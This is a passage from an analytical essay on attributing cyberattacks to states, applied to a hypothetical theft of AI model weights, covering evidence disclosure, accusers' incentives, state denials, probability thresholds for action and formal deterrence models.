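The framework is a useful list of questions, but it has no rule for how much each answer should count, so two officials could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to accuse the ministry. Egloff and Smeets accept this and say they did not set out to write an instruction manual.

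### Publishing the evidence

Publishing evidence with an accusation makes outsiders more likely to believe it, makes it easier for allies to support, and lets other victims check whether the same intruder attacked them. Edwards and colleagues note that experts doubted the charge against North Korea in the Sony case until more evidence came out.

In a survey experiment published in 2024, the political scientists Jardine, Porter and Shandler described hypothetical cyberattacks to about 2,000 Americans. Support for retaliation fell when the attribution was less certain, but respondents gave American allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. An American government could therefore probably win support at home for blaming China on fairly weak evidence, so public support is a poor test of whether the accusation is sound. The survey also stated how certain the attribution was, whereas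 after a real theft the public would have to decide whether to believe officials.

The main reason to withhold evidence is that it may reveal how investigators obtained it. If the allied service in the invented case is still reading the security company's chat, publishing one message would probably end that access. The Dutch did not have this problem in 2018 because they could show what the Russian officers had been carrying, including their passports, their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a military intelligence barracks to Moscow airport. Egloff and Smeets note that a similar display would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by breaking into Russian computers.

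Intruders also adapt to what a government publishes. If it publishes the address of a server, the intruder will probably abandon that server. Sometimes this helps, because an intruder who rebuilds in a hurry may make mistakes. A government can also expose the methods it is worst at detecting, so that the intruder switches to methods the government can detect more easily. Egloff and Smeets describe this as advanced work, and it requires a government to know which methods it struggles to detect.

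Using the stolen model as proof raises a similar difficulty, because a developer that publishes its secret trigger phrases can't rely on them again. It could publish a few and keep the rest secret.

Governments have not agreed on how much they should disclose. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* compares 164 official accusations (109 American, 32 German, 17 Australian and six Japanese) and finds no clear shared understanding of how to make them responsibly. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, argues that governments should explain and justify their accusations within reason. Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, wants international law to set a clear standard of evidence. She also wants many governments, companies and research groups to keep making attributions, even if states create an international body to do so.

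Eichensehr's second proposal would be valuable after a weight theft because several independent investigators can check each other's work. But few outsiders would have access to the developer's logs or model. Agreement among the investigators would add little if they had all relied on the developer's own summary.

### What the accusers want

A developer that has to disclose the theft of its weights has a reason to blame a foreign state, because customers and investors are more likely to forgive a company that lost to an intelligence service than one that was careless with its passwords. OpenAI had the opposite incentive in 2023, when it kept an intrusion secret, because a developer that can avoid disclosure may prefer a harmless culprit.

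A developer's accusation may also support a policy it already favors. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic already supported these controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. It could fairly reply that its policy views don't make its records less accurate. This reply would be more convincing if the developer let independent investigators examine its logs, including any that show its own mistakes.

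Security firms may have reasons not to name a state. In February 2026, Palo Alto Networks reported that a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia" had broken into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries in a spying campaign. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the group to Beijing and that executives had ordered the change (Insurance Journal, 2026). China had recently banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto's. The sources said that executives feared retaliation against the company's staff in China or its clients elsewhere.

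Palo Alto denied this. It first told Reuters that "Attribution is irrelevant", then said that the wording had nothing to do with Chinese procurement rules and reflected how best to inform and protect governments. The reply is partly convincing, because a government can remove an intruder without knowing its nationality. But the company had blamed China for other attacks as recently as September 2025. Its report also mentioned a time zone that includes China and an apparent focus on Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama, so a careful reader could guess that China was responsible. The report gave victims most of what they needed to defend themselves without explicitly accusing China.

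The Strategist's *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves* argues that this kind of silence makes companies and governments tolerate security threats for fear of losing money. That worry is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but the danger to a single firm's employees is also real. Palo Alto has five offices in China, and more than 70 people there list it as their employer on LinkedIn.

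Governments also have trade to protect. In late 2025 the United States halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Officials did not want to endanger a truce agreed on 30 October, under which the United States would not impose 100 percent tariffs and China would hold off on licensing rules for rare earth exports. A US official said the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", as quoted in Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their words and actions against China during economic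 talks. Other measures, including indictments and visa restrictions, were still possible.

Before a meeting of the two presidents planned for April 2026, the United States also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and several other security measures, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. Yet Kratsios sent his memo on distillation that April, a month before Trump was due in Beijing. The memo announced no penalties. A government in this position may find it easier to accuse than to punish, so a lack of sanctions is weak evidence of how sure its analysts are.

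### How accused states answer

An accused state usually denies the accusation and often demands proof. After Palo Alto's report, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that attribution was a complex technical issue and called for "sufficient evidence, rather than unfounded speculation and accusations". The request is fair, but it is also safe to make because the accused state knows that the accuser may be unable to publish its best evidence.

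A denial is almost worthless as evidence of innocence. Suppose innocent states always deny a theft and guilty ones do so 98 percent of the time. If the ministry in the invented case had a 57 percent chance of being responsible before it denied the charge, the chance afterwards is

(0.57 × 0.98) ÷ (0.57 × 0.98 + 0.43 × 1) ≈ 0.565.

An offer is more informative if making it would be dangerous for a guilty state. For example, the ministry could let a neutral team examine the security company's servers. But an innocent ministry might also refuse, because the servers would hold its other secrets.

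Officials may be more open in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged a campaign against American infrastructure. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning about US support for Taiwan. China continued to deny responsibility in public.

China also makes accusations, often through its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC). In September 2022, CVERC and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. They reported 41 kinds of hacking tools, 16 of which matched tools that the Shadow Brokers had released. They also said the attacks kept to American office hours and stopped on weekends and US holidays.

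Western investigators use the same kinds of evidence, and it has the same weaknesses here. Anyone could have downloaded the leaked tools, and working hours are easy to fake. The accusation may still be true, because a Chinese university that does military research is an obvious target for the NSA. American spying in Xi'an would weaken an American complaint that states should not do such things, but it would not make China innocent of an intrusion in the United States.

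CVERC has also tried to turn accusations back on the accuser. In 2024 it claimed that US agencies had invented the threat from Volt Typhoon, the group blamed for the infrastructure campaign, to get more money from Congress. Egloff and Smeets acknowledge that agencies benefit from such cases, but that doesn't show that the agencies invented the threat. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin went further and offered a reward for three people whom they called NSA agents, much as American prosecutors name Chinese officers. If the US government charges foreign spies over a weight theft, it should expect its own spies to be named in return.

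### How sure one must be before acting

The certainty a government needs depends on what its mistakes would cost. Suppose that punishing an innocent state would be four times as harmful as letting the guilty one go. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, punishment is the better choice when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4,

which means that *p* has to exceed 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. If punishing the wrong state were 19 times as harmful, the threshold would be 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent. In the vocabulary of US intelligence agencies, a judgement has to be at least "very likely" to pass the first threshold and "almost certain" to pass the second.

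How confident a government needs to be that a state is guilty depends on the response it is considering. Quietly questioning an ambassador does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that mistake would do a quarter as much harm as staying silent towards a guilty state, the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent. Sabotaging another country's data centre could start a conflict, so even 95 percent may be too low.

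In the invented case, a 57 percent probability for the ministry would justify the quiet question but not sanctions with an 80 percent threshold. The security company, at 73 percent, would also fall below that threshold, while the programmer, at 86 percent, would exceed it. A government that wants to act soon may therefore have to start with the programmer, the least important of the three. Prosecutors would still need more evidence, since an 86 percent chance of guilt leaves considerable room for reasonable doubt.

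The calculation does not include confidence in the estimate. Two 85 percent judgements pass the same threshold, even if one rests on a single defector and the other on a complete set of records. But a new document could easily overturn the first judgement, so the government has more reason to wait in that case, if it expects more evidence and waiting would do little harm. Officials should also decide how much harm each outcome would do before they know who the suspect is, so that they cannot choose numbers to justify what they already want to do.

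### Responses that need no culprit

Much of the urgent work after a theft does not depend on who did it. Once the developer knows how the thief got in, it can close the breach, replace stolen credentials and look for other copies that may have leaked. It can also send the addresses and file hashes from the attack to other developers. Axios reports that Kratsios' memo included a similar plan to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American AI companies.

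Some responses need an answer to only one of the four questions about the machine, the people, the organisation and the government. Police can seize the Dutch server once they can show that the weights passed through it. The developer can suspend an employee's access while it checks their alibi. When the United States seized QTFY's domains, it disrupted the group's products whichever customer was using them. Sanctioning a ministry, expelling diplomats and retaliating in kind all require identifying the government responsible.

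Governments can take their time over an accusation as long as they do everything else quickly. A developer that waits to identify the thief before fixing its security gives other thieves time to use the same route.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows with a formal model that better attribution often deters more attacks, but not always. Many officials assume that it will, because future thieves should take the risk of being caught into account if accusations lead to punishment.

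The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it attacks if the benefit is greater than the added risk of punishment. The defender sees only a signal, such as a suspicious server, which may be a false alarm or point to the wrong attacker. It may also miss the attack. The defender wants to punish the guilty but loses by punishing the innocent. If punishment reduces an attacker's payoff by 1, even certain punishment can't deter an attack worth more than 1 to that attacker.

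The defender gains *y* from punishing a guilty attacker and loses 1 − *y* from punishing an innocent one, so it punishes when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. This is the earlier threshold in another form. It is 80 percent when *y* = 0.2 and 95 percent when *y* = 0.05.

The most important result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. The defender suspects the aggressive attacker more after every attack and the others less, so the others run less risk when they attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. Aggressive states are also the most attractive to imitate in a false-flag attack.

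Baliga and colleagues illustrate how better detection can backfire, using an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. In each round, there is an equal chance that only Israel can attack, that only Saudi Arabia can, or that neither can. Iran punishes a suspect if it is more than 75 percent sure that the suspect attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look Saudi.

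With these signals, Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50 percent. When Iran sees an attack that looks Israeli, the probability that Israel did it is

(0.8 × 2/3) ÷ (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.76,

just enough to punish Israel. An attack that looks Saudi can only be Saudi, so Iran punishes that as well.

Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. When it next sees a Saudi-looking attack, the probability that Saudi Arabia did it is only

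(0.5 × 1/3) ÷ (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/3) ≈ 0.38.

Iran can no longer punish anyone after such a signal, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, and the probability that Israel is behind one falls to about 62 percent. Iran therefore stops punishing those too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. The chance of an attack in any round has risen from 43 percent to 67 percent, although Iran now detects more of the attacks.

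Looking for perfect proof can have a similar effect. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, the United States is more likely to think the alarm was false, so it punishes less often. North Korea then attacks in a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. A government that announces it can always recognise the ministry's malware might face the same problem when the next thief uses none.

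In the model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, or to detect more attacks if the defender can also identify who carried out the newly detected ones. This is a reason for AI developers to combine better alarms with the logs and marked copies that would help trace a thief.

The defender can also do better by committing in advance to punish more often than it would like to once an attack has happened. But it should not punish more often after every signal, and it may even have to punish less often when the evidence is ambiguous. It should aim the extra threats at the states that would respond to them most, which may not be the most aggressive ones. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) summarises this as hitting back hard when the origin of an attack is clear and showing restraint when it isn't.

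The examples use invented numbers, so they show what can happen but not how often. They also depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's detection is, and a foreign ministry may have only a vague idea of which logs an AI developer keeps. The value of the weights is a more serious problem for deterrence. If a ministry thinks the value of an unreleased model outweighs any sanctions it would face, it will try to steal the model no matter how good the attribution is.

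### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues model a narrower decision. Player A chooses whether to attack. If it does, its victim, B, chooses whether to blame A publicly. A may be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, and B may be knowledgeable, meaning that it can attribute the attack and knows whether A is vulnerable.

If B blames a vulnerable attacker, B gains *g*. If blame has no effect on A, B pays a cost *C*, because it looks powerless or because A retaliates. If B says nothing, it pays a smaller cost *n*, for example in public anger at its inaction. A victim who does not know whether A is vulnerable has to rely on *v*, the probability that it is. Blame is the better choice when

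*v* × *g* − (1 − *v*) × *C* > −*n*, or *v* > (*C* − *n*) ÷ (*g* + *C*).

Suppose *C* = 8, *g* = 2 and *n* = 1. The victim should then blame A if there is more than a 70 percent chance that blame will hurt A. If the theft reaches the newspapers and silence becomes more damaging, raising *n* to 4, the threshold falls to 40 percent. A leak could therefore push a government into accusing the ministry even though the evidence has not improved.

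A knowledgeable victim always blames an attacker that is vulnerable to blame. It may even blame one that isn't, if staying silent would harm the victim more than a futile accusation. An attacker that can't be hurt by blame always attacks. A vulnerable attacker will still attack a victim that is sure to blame it if it gains more from the attack than it loses from being blamed.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks, and should instead reduce what the attacker can gain or make blame more damaging to the attacker. For model weights, reducing the gain would mean better security, and making blame more damaging might mean agreeing on sanctions with allies before any theft.

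This conclusion is too strong, even in the paper's model. A vulnerable attacker facing a hesitant victim does not attack if it thinks the victim is likely enough to be knowledgeable. If the attacker would gain 3 from the theft and lose 5 from being blamed, that probability has to exceed 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent. A reputation for good attribution can therefore deter an attack.

The model also leaves out innocent third states that the victim might blame by mistake. A government could use the model to decide whether an accusation would hurt the ministry, but the government would still have to weigh the probability that the ministry is guilty against the harm that being wrong would cause.
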